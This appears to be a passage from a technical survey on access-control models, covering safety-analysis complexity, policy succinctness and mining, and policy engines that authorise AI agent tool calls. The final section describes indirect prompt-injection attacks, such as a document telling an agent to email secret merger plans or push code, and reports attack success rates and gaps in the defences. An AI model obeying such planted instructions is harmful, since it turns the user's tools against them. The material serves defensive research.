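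These algorithms track only one user because URA97 keeps administrative roles separate from ordinary ones. That separation doesn't hold in the company where any member of the support role may add anyone to it. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato write in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that the only known method for such policies had been to track every user, which produces too many states for practical tools. Jha and colleagues point out that the problem is still in PSPACE.

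The difficulty of the analysis also depends on the form of the question. *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, by Li and Tripunitara, defines a wider family of problems, including whether everyone who meets one condition on roles will always meet another. Jha and colleagues explain that this question can be intractable even under very simple rules for change, because the conditions can encode arbitrary logical formulas.

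### Statements that other parties can add

An analysis of an RT policy has to specify which roles may gain statements and which may lose them. RT has no negation, so two extreme states answer most questions about one person:

- To find out whether Erik could ever join a role, treat every role that may gain statements as if it contained everyone.
- To find out whether Dana will always keep a role, remove every statement that someone could withdraw.

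Both tests take polynomial time. It is harder to determine whether one role will always contain another, for example whether all of EOrg's preferred customers will always be students. New statements can enlarge both roles, so checking the extreme states is not enough. Tripunitara and Li report that such questions are still decidable for the version of RT that has both role chains and role intersections.

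Deciding whether one RT role always contains another is PSPACE-hard, because RT roles can behave like the states of a finite automaton. If A.p and A.q represent two states, the statement A.q ← A.p.friend represents a transition from A.p to A.q along a "friend" edge. Other parties can add any edges, so one role always contains another only if its automaton accepts every sequence of labels that the other's automaton accepts. Checking this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

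RT has no state-matching reduction to HRU, yet questions about one person's access are easy in RT and undecidable in HRU. A model that is harder to analyze is therefore not necessarily more expressive.

### Attributes with finitely many values

In Jin's GURA model, an administrator can change one of a user's attribute values if the user's current values meet a condition. The restricted rGURA_G schemes also let users inherit values from groups. Deciding whether a user can ever acquire certain values is PSPACE-complete in general for these schemes, though some restricted cases can be solved in polynomial time.

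Inheritance can give people indirect control over attributes. Suppose a manager may give confidential clearance to anyone whose department is Finance, and members of the group Budget inherit this department. Whoever can add people to Budget can then make them eligible for clearance, even without permission to set their department directly.

Ahmed proves that safety is decidable for ABACα by translating ABACα into preUCON-A with finite attribute domains. PreUCON-A is a usage-control model with mutable attributes, such as the session flag in R5. Ahmed also defines an extension of ABACα that is exactly as expressive as finite-domain preUCON-A, but leaves open whether ABACα itself is less expressive.

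If the entities are fixed and each attribute has finitely many values, there are only finitely many states. Both models can create new objects, but safety is still decidable because the rules cannot distinguish between objects with the same attribute values. Three attributes with 10 values each give 1,000 kinds of object, however many objects there are.

An analysis can count the objects of each kind. If each command checks and changes one subject and one object, and never tests that a kind of object is absent, the system is a Petri net, a model in which each step removes tokens from some places and adds them to others. The counts can grow without limit, but an algorithm can still decide whether a net can ever put a token in a given place.

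This argument fails once entities can refer to each other. The attribute-based access matrix (ABAM) combines attributes with HRU's matrix, whose rights can link subjects into an unlimited Turing machine tape. *On the Relationship Between Finite Domain ABAM and PreUCONA* (Alshehri and Sandhu, 2016) notes that safety is therefore undecidable for ABAM even if every attribute has a finite domain. It also defines a restricted version, RL-ABAM2, that is equivalent to preUCON-A. Ahmed's undecidability proof for ABACα with unlimited entity attributes also simulates a Turing machine.

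### Changes to a graph of relationships

In the administrative models of Stoller, of Cheng, Bijon and Sandhu, and of Crampton and Sellwood, relationships determine who may change relationships. Stoller's model also covers changes to the policy. Cheng and colleagues add cascading revocation, in which removing one edge also removes the edges that depend on it.

Here too, rules that are harmless on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose a folder's owner may add viewers to it, and anyone who can edit two folders may put one inside the other. Erik owns the folder Temp, and Noor can edit both Temp and Payroll. If Noor moves Payroll into Temp, R3 lets everyone Erik has added to Temp read the payroll documents, even though neither Erik nor Noor changed Payroll's list of viewers.

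When the set of nodes is fixed, the results for roles also hold for relationship graphs. A graph with n nodes and k labels has at most k·n² edges, so it fits in polynomial memory, and checking a path condition takes polynomial time. A search through all reachable graphs therefore needs polynomial memory. If the rules can add and remove edges and can test for both present and absent edges, they can also simulate URA97, using one edge label for each role. Safety is then PSPACE-complete. If neither the rules nor the policy can test for an absent path, deletions never help anyone gain access. An algorithm can then decide safety in polynomial time by adding every permitted edge until nothing changes.

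Unlimited creation of nodes can make the safety problem undecidable in ReBAC. An access matrix is a graph in which a right r in the cell for s and o is an edge labelled r from s to o. A ReBAC model can therefore simulate every HRU system, for which safety is undecidable in general, if a single operation can test several edges, create a node and change several edges.

Creation alone does not make safety undecidable. The Take-Grant scheme can create nodes but has only a few fixed rules for passing rights along edges, and Jha and colleagues note that its safety problem can be solved in linear time. For each of the three administrative models, whether safety is decidable and how complex it is depend on which tests and changes the model's operations can combine.

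Safety analysis is also hard for graphs with attribute containers. In 2025, Tan, Davies and colleagues proved that safety in their simplified NGAC model is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Mutually exclusive attributes brought their algorithm close to its worst case, much as constraints on roles make URA97 harder to analyze.

| Model | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| HRU, with or without deletion | Can a right leak? | Undecidable |
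| HRU without creation | Can a right leak? | PSPACE-complete |
| HRU with one operation per command | Can a right leak? | NP-complete, polynomial for fixed commands |
| Take-Grant | Can a subject obtain a right? | Linear |
| URA97 | Can a user join a role? | PSPACE-complete |
| URA97 without revocation | Can a user join a role? | NP-complete |
| URA97 without "not" or constraints | Can a user join a role? | Linear |
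| URA97 without conditions on assignment | Can a user join a role? | Polynomial |
| RT | Can a person join a role, or lose it? | Polynomial |
| RT with chains and intersections | Will one role always contain another? | Decidable, PSPACE-hard |
| rGURA_G | Can a user acquire certain attribute values? | PSPACE-complete, polynomial in some restricted cases |
| ABACα and finite-domain preUCON-A | Can a subject obtain a right? | Decidable |
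| Finite-domain ABAM | Can a subject obtain a right? | Undecidable |
| ABACα with unlimited entity attributes | Can a subject obtain a right? | Undecidable |
| Simplified NGAC | Can a user obtain an access? | coNP-complete under mild assumptions |
| Fixed nodes, tests for present and absent edges | Can a user obtain an access? | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed nodes, no tests for absence | Can a user obtain an access? | Polynomial |
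| Graph with HRU-style operations | Can a user obtain an access? | Undecidable |

### Analysis tools

Ordinary policies need not be hard to analyse, even though the worst case is in PSPACE. Jha and colleagues tested URA97 policies with NuSMV, a model checker that explores the reachable states, and XSB, a logic-programming system. Their program first discards rules that cannot affect the answer, such as those whose conditions can never hold.

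For a random policy with 100 roles and 250 rules, this left 20 rules, and both tools finished in less than a second. Without this step, neither could solve the problem within its time and memory limits. Another policy had only 25 roles, but 57 of its 79 rules remained. NuSMV took 73 seconds on it, and XSB ran out of memory. The number of relevant rules therefore seems to matter more than the number of roles, although all the policies were either random or designed by hand to be difficult.

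A safety result for a fixed set of users and roles may no longer hold after an organization adds a user or a role. In *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies*, Armando and Ranise (2010) present a method that covers any finite number of users and roles. It works backwards from the unwanted state, using logical formulas that each represent a set of states. They prove that the search always ends if the rules use "not" only in restricted ways.

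Cedar's solver-based comparison of fixed policies cannot show whether Erik could ever become a viewer of a folder, because it does not include the rules for who may change the data.

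## Policy size in equally expressive models

The time complexity of safety analysis is measured against the length of the policy, which depends on the language. Two languages can express the same decisions even though one needs a single line and the other needs thousands of rules. The more compact language is called more succinct.

### Families of policies

A single policy is a poor basis for comparing languages, because a designer can always add a keyword that stands for that policy. The usual definition of succinctness therefore uses a family of policies P₁, P₂, P₃, …. Language A is exponentially more succinct than language B on this family if the shortest version of Pₙ grows at most polynomially with n in A but exponentially in B. B may be exponentially more succinct than A on another family.

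Suppose that a user may read a document exactly when the two agree on n attributes, such as department and region, and each attribute has k possible values. One attribute rule is enough:

a₁(u) = a₁(d) and … and aₙ(u) = aₙ(d).

RBAC needs at least kⁿ roles if every combination of values occurs among both users and documents:

1. For each combination c, choose a user u_c and a document d_c with those values. The policy lets u_c read d_c, so u_c must have some role with permission to read d_c.
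2. Suppose that one role did this for two different combinations, c and c′. Then u_c could also read d_c′, although they differ on at least one attribute.
3. Each combination therefore needs its own role.

With five attributes of 10 values each, RBAC needs 100,000 roles for this policy, one per combination. The earlier encoding of attributes as roles uses exactly that many, so no other encoding could use fewer. A role hierarchy does not reduce this number, because the argument also applies to inherited roles. However, only combinations that occur need roles, so a company with 300 employees never needs more than 300.

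The number is so large because a single role is enough to grant access in RBAC. If a document could require several roles at once, 50 roles would be enough, one for each value of each attribute.

The second family involves counting. Suppose a large refund may go ahead if at least 5 of 10 fraud checks pass. A language with counting needs one expression, such as count(c₁, …, c₁₀) ≥ 5. If rules can only join conditions with "and", the policy needs 252 rules, one for each way to choose 5 of the 10 checks.

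To see why, suppose that exactly five checks pass. Some rule must permit the refund, and it can require only checks from those five. If it required fewer than five, it would also permit a refund that passed fewer than five. It must therefore require all five, so each choice of five checks needs its own rule. Requiring at least 10 of 20 checks takes 184,756 rules. Letting rules also test that a check has failed does not reduce these numbers, because each rule would still have to require the same passes.

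Allowing "or" inside a rule adds no expressive power, but it can make a policy shorter. For example, the 10 checks can be divided into two groups of five. At least five checks pass if, for some i from 0 to 5, at least i pass in the first group and at least 5 − i in the second. Individual checks appear 160 times in this version of the policy, compared with 1,260 times in the 252 rules.

### Stored data

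A short policy can depend on a large amount of stored data. Suppose users may read documents from their own department and region, and there are 10 departments and 10 regions. Each of the 100 combinations has 10 users and 10 documents.

| System | Rules or roles | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute rule | 1 rule | 4,000 attribute values |
| RBAC | 100 roles | 2,000 role and permission assignments |
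| Access lists | none | 10,000 entries |

RBAC stores the least data here, because one role assignment replaces two attribute values. But adding an eleventh region would require 10 new roles in RBAC and no new rule in ABAC. The company may also need the attribute values for other purposes, in which case they don't really count as data stored for access control.

For R3, Datalog's two `below` rules look much shorter than RT's 1,110 statements, but they depend on as many stored "contains" facts.

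A language that cannot follow relationships may need duplicate data. Bui, Stoller and Li (2018), in *Greedy and Evolutionary Algorithms for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies*, give the example of a rule about a user's college, which their language can express as user.dept.college = ENG. XACML cannot look up an attribute of the user's department, so administrators usually give each user a separate "college" attribute. With 1,000 users in 20 departments, this means storing 2,000 department and college values instead of 1,020.

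### Formulas and lists

LaBAC, a label-based model from Biswas and colleagues, is a simple ABAC model whose policies are lists instead of formulas. Users and objects each have a set of labels, and the policy for an action is a list of pairs, each containing a user label and an object label. A user may perform the action on an object if one of the user's active labels and one of the object's labels form a pair on the list.

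Hierarchies shorten the list of pairs. If managers are senior to employees and "protected" is senior to "public", the single pair (employee, protected) lets both groups read both protected and public documents, which would take four pairs without hierarchies.

LaBAC can encode RBAC compactly, with one user label per role and one object label for each combination of role and operation. For example, 50 roles and four operations need 50 user labels and 200 object labels. But LaBAC is no more compact than RBAC for the policy on matching attributes. A user label gives its holders access to a fixed set of objects, just as a role does, so the same proof shows that LaBAC needs at least 100,000 user labels.

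In *A Comparison of Logical-Formula and Enumerated Authorization Policy ABAC Models*, Biswas, Sandhu and Krishnan extend the list approach to several attributes and conclude that lists and formulas are equally expressive when all attributes have finitely many values. They turn a list into a formula by joining the conditions within each entry with "and" and the entries with "or". They turn a formula into a list by writing out every combination of values that makes it true.

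The first translation keeps the policy about the same length, but the second can make it exponentially longer. The condition "age is at least 18" needs an entry for every possible age from 18 up, and the rule for five matching attributes needs 100,000 entries.

The published definition does not quite support the equivalence. An entry applies if the user has at least the listed values, so gaining another value can never remove access. This means no list can express "managers who are not directors", although a formula can. Biswas (2017), in *Enumerated Authorization Policy ABAC Models*, instead requires the user's values to match the entry exactly. This makes the equivalence hold but makes some lists much longer. If there are 10 roles and users can have any set of them, 512 of the 1,024 possible sets include "manager", so a rule for all managers needs 512 entries instead of one.

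Biswas also shows that a single attribute can replace several by combining their values. He notes that 10 roles and 10 locations can give 100 combined values, which is correct if each user has one role and one location. But his general construction lets users have any set of roles and any set of locations, so it needs 1,024 × 1,024 combined values, or more than a million.

Biswas considers lists easier to review because reviewing them avoids the satisfiability problem that arises with formulas such as XACML's. Reviewing a list takes time polynomial in its length, but the list may be exponentially longer than the formula. For the policy on five matching attributes, the list has 100,000 entries, while a reviewer can understand the equivalent formula at a glance.

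### Finding the fewest roles

Policy mining searches for a short policy that grants an existing set of permissions. It can show how compactly a model describes particular data, whereas the proofs above concern policies chosen to make the difference in size large.

Suppose Dana may look up orders and issue refunds, Noor may issue refunds and read documents, and Erik may do all three. Giving each person a separate role takes three roles, but two are enough:

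- one for looking up orders and issuing refunds, held by Dana and Erik
- one for issuing refunds and reading documents, held by Erik and Noor

In a table with a row for each user and a column for each permission, a role covers a block of permitted cells, whose rows and columns need not be adjacent. Blocks can overlap, and the number of candidate blocks can grow exponentially. Finding the fewest roles means covering all the permitted cells, and no forbidden ones, with as few blocks as possible, which is an NP-hard problem.

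*Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (Xu and Stoller, 2013) proves that finding the shortest ABAC policy is also NP-hard. The proof reduces a version of role mining to this problem, one that minimises the number of user and permission assignments instead of the number of roles. When the only attributes are the identifiers of users and resources, a rule consists of a set of users and a set of resources, so it works like a role. Its size equals the number of assignments that the role would need. An efficient algorithm for finding the shortest ABAC policy would therefore solve this role-mining problem efficiently.

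### Mining attribute rules

Xu and Stoller measure policy size by weighted structural complexity. With all weights equal to 1, the size of a rule is the number of attribute values, operations and user-resource comparisons in it. In one of their examples, users may read or request a task if it is not proprietary, belongs to one of their projects and requires only expertise they have. This rule has size 6 because it contains two attribute values, two operations and two comparisons. The measure does not count stored attribute data.

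Their algorithm starts by building a rule that covers one permission, then tries to generalise it by replacing specific values with comparisons, such as "the user's department equals the document's department". Finally, it merges and simplifies the rules and chooses those that cover the most remaining permissions for their size. It cannot produce rules with "not" or numerical inequalities, and it does not always find the shortest policy.

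Xu and Stoller tested the algorithm on three sample policies that they wrote themselves. They generated the permissions that each policy grants and then tried to recover the policy from them. The largest data sets they describe were:

| Sample policy | Original rules | Users | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 10 | 920 | 24,077 |
| Health care | 9 | 400 | 3,098 |
| Project management | 11 | 200 | 1,920 |

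The algorithm recovered all three policies with only small differences. The paper reports that role-based policies are often much larger, but it does not measure this on its samples.

On randomly generated policies, the average ratio of original to mined policy size ranged from 1.79, where the original rules had many unnecessary conditions, down to 0.84. At 0.84, the mined policies were usually longer than the originals, so the algorithm missed shorter policies that were known to exist. A large mined policy therefore does not prove that the model has no smaller equivalent policy.

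These tests also began with permissions generated from a short attribute policy, so they cannot show whether a real organisation's permissions have such a short description. Xu and Stoller knew of no suitable public data from real organisations. According to *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025), large, high-quality data sets for access control are still rare.

A recent method uses a language model to suggest rules. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation, Not Selection*, point out that the usual selection algorithm can only choose from the candidate rules it receives. If the candidates include an optimal set of s rules, the algorithm selects at most s(1 + ln m) rules to cover m permitted requests. For s = 9 and m = 1,000, this guarantees only a policy of at most 71 rules. The bound is not guaranteed if the candidates don't include an optimal set.

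Earlier methods find candidate rules from patterns in an access log, so they miss rules for rare exceptions. Kumar and colleagues add candidates that a language model suggests from the attribute names. In two business settings, with five runs in each, the combined method averaged 9.2 to 9.6 rules, compared with 11.2 to 14.6 for the older method alone and an optimum of 9. It also made four to seven times fewer false grants.

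The method rejects any suggestion that would allow a request recorded as denied in the log. Kumar and colleagues say that a bad suggestion can therefore waste effort but "never grant access". This can be true only for the logged denials, because a rule can still wrongly allow a request that nobody has made yet. Their results include some false grants.

### Mining relationship rules

Bui, Stoller and Li adapted Xu and Stoller's algorithm to relationships and developed an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate rules and keeps the best. They tested both on four small sample policies and on two larger case studies based on software from real companies. Both algorithms recovered the small policies exactly or almost exactly. On the case studies, the first algorithm's rules were on average 84% similar to a simplified version of the original, and the evolutionary algorithm's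 rules were 91% similar. Both algorithms are designed to produce rules that grant exactly the permissions in the data, so these percentages measure how similarly the rules are written.

Their language has no repetition, so it can describe R3 only for a folder tree of known depth. They note that repetition would be easy to add but that mining policies with it might be difficult.

The search is hard even without repetition. If every entity had 10 relationships to follow, there would be 1,000 paths of length three. In *Efficient and Extensible Policy Mining for Relationship-Based Access Control*, Bui, Stoller and Le (2019) train a neural network to predict which conditions are likely to be useful and search only those. They report that this was significantly faster and gave better policies on synthetic data.

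Their size measure counts each step in a path. A rule with user.dept.college is therefore one unit longer than the same rule with user.college, but the shorter rule needs the duplicate data described above. An organisation that chooses a design by this measure alone could end up with shorter rules but more data to update.

### Whether shorter policies are better

Mining guarantees at most that the new policy gives the right decisions for the current data, so a shorter policy can be less safe. In Xu and Stoller's health care example, the algorithm removed the condition that a resource must be an item in a health record. The condition made no difference because the rules also tested the resource's topic, and only health record items had topics. But if the hospital later gave topics to another kind of resource, the shorter rules could grant access to it by mistake. Xu and Stoller let an administrator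 mark attributes that the algorithm must not remove. When resource type was marked, the algorithm recovered all three sample policies exactly.

Xu and Stoller justify their size measure by citing work by Beckerle and Martucci, which they say found concise policies easier to manage. But the shortest policy is not always the easiest to change correctly. In an example from Biswas, managers may read top-secret documents from the office or from home. If the policy is a list, an administrator can stop access from home by deleting one entry. If it is a formula, the edit depends on how the formula is written, and Biswas gives three equivalent versions that each need a different change.

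## Evidence from systems that authorise agent tool calls

The theorems in earlier sections show what a rule language can express, but not whether more expressive rules stop more harmful tool calls. Since 2025, researchers and vendors have built policy engines for AI agents, and some have tested them against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. None of these studies varies the access control model while keeping the agent, tasks, attacks and enforcement software fixed, so they provide only indirect evidence about which differences between models matter for stopping harmful calls.

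### What the rules can use

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy as a list of "allow" and "forbid" rules, each for one tool. A rule's conditions can compare the call's arguments, match them against patterns and use "not". Forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes a policy for each task and proposes updates as the agent works. An update takes effect without approval only if the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked.

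*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, which uses Datalog with recursion and stratified negation. Its rules can refer to the user's roles, the tool's arguments and a graph of past events. The graph's nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an edge means that one event may have influenced a later one. Deny rules override allow rules.

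Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, uses Cedar. Its policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks all calls by default, and policies permit particular ones. An example policy in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* combines R1 and part of R2 by letting a user with the role "refund-agent" issue refunds of less than 200.

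The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, requires OAuth 2.1, according to Ibrahim and Li. Under OAuth, a user approves a token with a list of scopes, such as permission to read documents. A scope resembles a role that is active in a session. It can limit Dana's assistant to `lookup_order`, but the token cannot record what the assistant reads after the token is issued.

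| System | Tool arguments | Folder hierarchies | Earlier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Yes | Only as patterns in path names | Only through policy updates |
| FORGE | Yes | Recursive rules | Event graph |
| AgentCore | Yes | Only if the request represents documents as entities | Only through outside code |
| Ibrahim and Li's OpenFGA layer | Through conditions | Yes | Only as stored relations |

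### Results under attack

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with injected instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent.

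In these tests, Progent automatically approved every update that added permissions, to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% figure does not measure how well requiring approval protects against attacks. With the initial policy alone, the attack success rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every added permission, the rate was zero. Only 6% of updates needed review.

Palumbo and colleagues also used AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but their unprotected agent fell for only 25.2% of attacks, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable. They compared four defences in five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In the results below, every agent also had the user's request repeated to it after each batch of tool results:

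| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow policy blocks any consequential call once the agent has seen untrusted content. The provenance policy instead checks where the call's arguments came from. For example, it can allow an email to an address the user supplied, even if the agent has read an untrusted web page.

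This is the closest to a controlled comparison, because both policies ran in the same engine with the same agent and attacks. Checking individual arguments nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, with little difference in security. But both policies are Datalog programs, so the result doesn't compare two access control models.

The list of permitted tools contains only names, so core RBAC could enforce it. It stopped most of the attacks that succeeded when repeating the request was the only defence. This suggests much of the benefit comes from withholding tools a task does not need. However, a language model chose the list for each task, which ordinary RBAC does not do. Shi and colleagues found that this defence completed fewer tasks and stopped fewer attacks than Progent, which they attribute to its inability to check arguments.

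The policy check takes little time. In a customer service test with 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision time was 0.19 milliseconds measured on the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured at the agent. Blocked calls add more time because the agent then tries something else. On AgentDojo, runs averaged 5.9 seconds with the repeated request alone, 7.7 seconds with the provenance policy and 10.2 seconds with the information-flow policy.

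### Adding agents to an existing graph

Ibrahim and Li want an agent to have its own identity but to get access only through a person. They add agents, sessions and scopes to an existing OpenFGA model. For Dana's assistant, the new relations could be:

- Dana delegates to the agent `helper`, perhaps with an expiry time.
- `helper` has an active session in the scope "support desk".
- The Support folder belongs to that scope.

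Agents can delegate to other agents, and scopes can contain other scopes. For a permission r on object o, let r_D(o) be the set of users who already have it. The extended permission is

r(o) = r_D(o) ∪ (S(o) ∩ C_r(o)).

S(o) contains the agents with a session in the object's scope or a scope above it. C_r(o) contains the agents connected to a person with permission r by a chain of delegations. Dana is a viewer of Support, so `helper` can read `limits.txt`. If the delegation expires or the session leaves the scope, access fails at the next check.

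Ibrahim and Li prove two properties under six conditions:

- The names of the new types and relations do not occur in the old model.
- Every delegation chain starts from a set that contains only people.
- Everyone in that set already has the permission.
- No agent is also a user in the old model.
- The recursive definitions are well-founded.
- If the new rules pass a permission from a folder to its contents, the old rules do too.

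Under the preservation result, every existing user has the same access as before. The added set S(o) ∩ C_r(o) contains only agents, and no existing user is an agent, so the union cannot add or remove a user.

The soundness result is that if an agent has permission r on o, then some person has that permission, a valid chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in a suitable scope. The agent cannot be in r_D(o), so it must be in both S(o) and C_r(o). Membership of S(o) gives the session. Membership of C_r(o) gives the person and the chain, by induction on the folder hierarchy. The chain starts either from someone with permission on o itself or from someone with permission on a folder above it, who also has permission on o by the last condition.

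These results do not require the person who starts a session to be the person whose delegation grants access. Suppose Dana and Erik share an assistant and have both delegated to it, but only Dana may view Payroll. Erik starts a session in the scope that contains Payroll. Dana's delegation puts the assistant in C_r(o), and Erik's session puts it in S(o), so the assistant can read payroll files while working for Erik. All the conditions of the soundness theorem hold. Giving each user a separate agent identity would prevent this.

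Ibrahim and Li also overstate what the schema guarantees in their coding example. A document-reading agent opens a malicious document that contains instructions to push code, and they argue that the push fails because the agent has only a read delegation. But the schema uses the same delegation relation for every permission. If the user can edit the repository and the agent has a session in the repository's scope, the formula gives the agent edit access too. To prevent this, the delegation needs a condition that names the permitted action, or the repository needs its own scope.

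Implementers also have to be careful with recursive rules. The old definition of "viewer" may include "viewer from parent", and the proof relies on "viewer" in that rule still meaning the old relation. If it means the extended relation, an agent that can view a folder can also view all its subfolders, including those in scopes where it has no session.

Both results apply to a single state and do not include rules for who may add delegations or sessions, which a safety analysis would also need.

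Ibrahim and Li measured the overhead using generated data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest case had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 tuples.

| | Median check before | Median check after | Increase in mean check time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 2.0–5.3 ms | 2.2–6.8 ms | 1.10 to 2.20 times |
| Slack | 2.0–3.7 ms | 2.0–4.5 ms | 1.01 to 2.16 times |

The mean check time rose more than the median because a minority of checks became much slower. Median write times were between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds, and memory use rose by at most 20%. The original model was tested only with checks, while one in five operations on the extended model was a write, so the figures combine the effects of having a larger graph and updating it. The experiment included no attacks.

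### Tool arguments and folder trees

The best evidence on which rules agents actually break comes from Palumbo and colleagues' test on τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark. Three models handled airline and retail requests under policies with dozens of Datalog rules. FORGE blocked 246 calls in 1,968 trials, some of them for more than one reason:

| Reason for refusal | Calls | What the rule has to check |
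|---|---|---|
| Missing verification or consent | 85 | Earlier messages and tool results |
| Ineligible request or unsupported reason | 71 | Stored data and the conversation |
| Wrong service, refund or payment details | 71 | Arguments |
| Unchanged or incomplete item lists | 27 | Arguments |
| Change to an order that an earlier change had locked | 15 | Earlier calls |

A list of permitted tools could not have separated these calls from legitimate uses of the same tools. For example, 24 refusals concerned where a refund should go, and the agent needed the refund tool for its work.

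Across the three models, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini's airline score fell slightly. These scores are a weak measure of compliance because the benchmark mainly checks the final result. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

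How a system represents a request can matter as much as its policy language. In Classmethod's AgentCore example, the resource is the gateway, and the refund is only an argument. A policy in this form can compare the refund amount with 200, but it cannot look up the order's currency, which R2 requires. If a document's identifier is just a string among the arguments, Cedar's "in" operator cannot find the folders above it, so the policy cannot enforce R3 even though Cedar can express it.

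Progent could approximate R3 by matching path names, much as folder-tree constraints do in Datalog. FORGE used recursion to follow influence between events, and Ibrahim and Li used it for folders but measured only speed. None of the attack tests measured whether recursive rules over a folder tree stop more attacks, so the case for recursion in R3 still depends on the logical results.

### Negation and missing facts

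FORGE, Progent and Cedar all allow negation, so they can express R4. A rule that denies emails that are based on untrusted input lets an email through if nobody labelled the input, as with R4's unlabelled messages. A rule that denies calls without an approval instead blocks an approved call if the system loses the record of the approval.

Palumbo and colleagues faced a similar problem in their provenance policy. A rule that checks every destination of an email is satisfied if the call contains no destination, so they added a rule that refuses calls with an empty destination field.

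They also describe extra edges in the event graph as conservative because an extra dependency can only cause more blocking, but this holds only for rules that deny a call because of something it depends on. If a rule allows a call because it depends on an approval, an extra edge can let the call through. In their airline policy, a customer's confirmation can come from anywhere in the earlier conversation and need not concern the same reservation, so a "yes" to one change can count as consent to another.

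Their coding-agent policy, which blocks a push until a security scan has followed every edit, has the same problem. An extra edge from an edit to a scan would make an unscanned edit look safe.

### Why R5 needs memory

R5 forbids outside email once the assistant has read a confidential document in a session. It therefore allows the assistant to email a customer at the start of a session, but refuses the same call if the assistant has already read a confidential document.

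Suppose a policy engine computes its decision as d(q, γ), where q is the request and γ is the stored state. If reading a document does not change γ, both emails have the same q and γ, so d gives the same decision for both. One of those decisions must be wrong, however expressive the language for d is. Roles, attributes and relationships are therefore all insufficient if they stay fixed during the session.

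Schneider's security automata describe what is missing. Palumbo and colleagues cite them as a characterisation of the safety properties that a runtime monitor can enforce. A security automaton reads a session's actions one by one and moves between states. If the current state has no transition for an action, the monitor blocks it. R5 needs two states:

| Current state | Read confidential document | Send outside email | Anything else |
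|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Move to Exposed | Stay in Clean | Stay in Clean |
| Exposed | Stay in Exposed | Block | Stay in Exposed |

One bit of memory is therefore enough for R5, but other rules need more. A limit of three refunds per session needs a counter, and a limit on their total value needs a running sum. Palumbo and colleagues use such a sum to stop their coding agent from making more edits once it has more than 1,000 lines of unscanned changes.

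A monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point in the session. It cannot enforce "every customer eventually gets a reply" by blocking calls, because a reply could still come later.

The memory can be a mutable attribute, such as the session flag described earlier, or a set of recorded facts from which rules derive the same information, as in FORGE:

```
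exposed(E) :- confidential_result(E).
exposed(E) :- depends_on(E, F), exposed(F).
deny(A) :- outside_email(A), exposed(A).
```

Recorded facts take more storage than a flag but can cover several agents. If one agent reads a confidential document and sends a summary to a second agent, which then tries to send an email based on it, a flag on the first agent's session does not affect the second agent's session. Under FORGE's rules, the summary depends on the document and the email depends on the summary, so the engine blocks the email. This works only if the monitoring software records the message between the agents.

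AgentCore can keep state outside Cedar. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes custom code that runs before or after each tool call. This code could set and check the session flag, as in an XACML deployment, but an analysis of the Cedar policies alone would not cover it.

Progent's changing policy can also serve as memory. After the assistant reads a confidential document, an update could restrict `send_email` to company addresses. This update needs no approval because it only removes permissions. However, Progent guarantees that permissions do not grow without approval. R5 requires them to shrink after a particular event, and nothing else in Progent enforces this if the language model fails to propose the update.

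In one experiment, Palumbo and colleagues compared rules with and without memory. A GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarise a document that contained instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. All five attacks succeeded when the only safeguard was a prompt telling the agent not to leak data, and none succeeded under any of three FORGE policies. Two of the policies used mandatory access control with fixed clearances, and the third blocked outside email only after both untrusted and sensitive material had reached the agent.

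The agent also completed all the legitimate tasks, but these involved email only to colleagues. The fixed clearances would block harmless email to outsiders, while the policy with memory would allow it. The experiment did not test this difference, so it shows that both approaches can stop the attack but does not measure what memory adds.

### Checking a policy before it takes effect

Progent's approval mechanism depends on a simple policy language without recursion, which lets a solver compare the old and new policies, as with Cedar. No algorithm can make this comparison for all recursive Datalog policies, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their own analyses are not always complete. If a system let a language model rewrite arbitrary FORGE policies, it could not always tell whether an update added permissions.

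Shi and colleagues' overview defines an expansion as an update that allows a strictly larger set of calls. By that definition, replacing permission to read email with permission to send it would not be an expansion, because neither set contains the other. Their formal definition correctly requires approval for any update that allows a new call, including this one.

Another of Progent's guarantees is wrong as stated. Progent can combine a fixed general policy G with a policy P for the current task, and the paper claims that the combination allows only calls that G allows. But P decides any call that G does not mention. If G allows only `read_doc` and P allows `issue_refund`, the combination allows both, although G alone would block refunds by default. Only G's explicit "forbid" rules are certain to still apply, so a company that wants to rule out refunds in every task has to forbid them explicitly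 in G.

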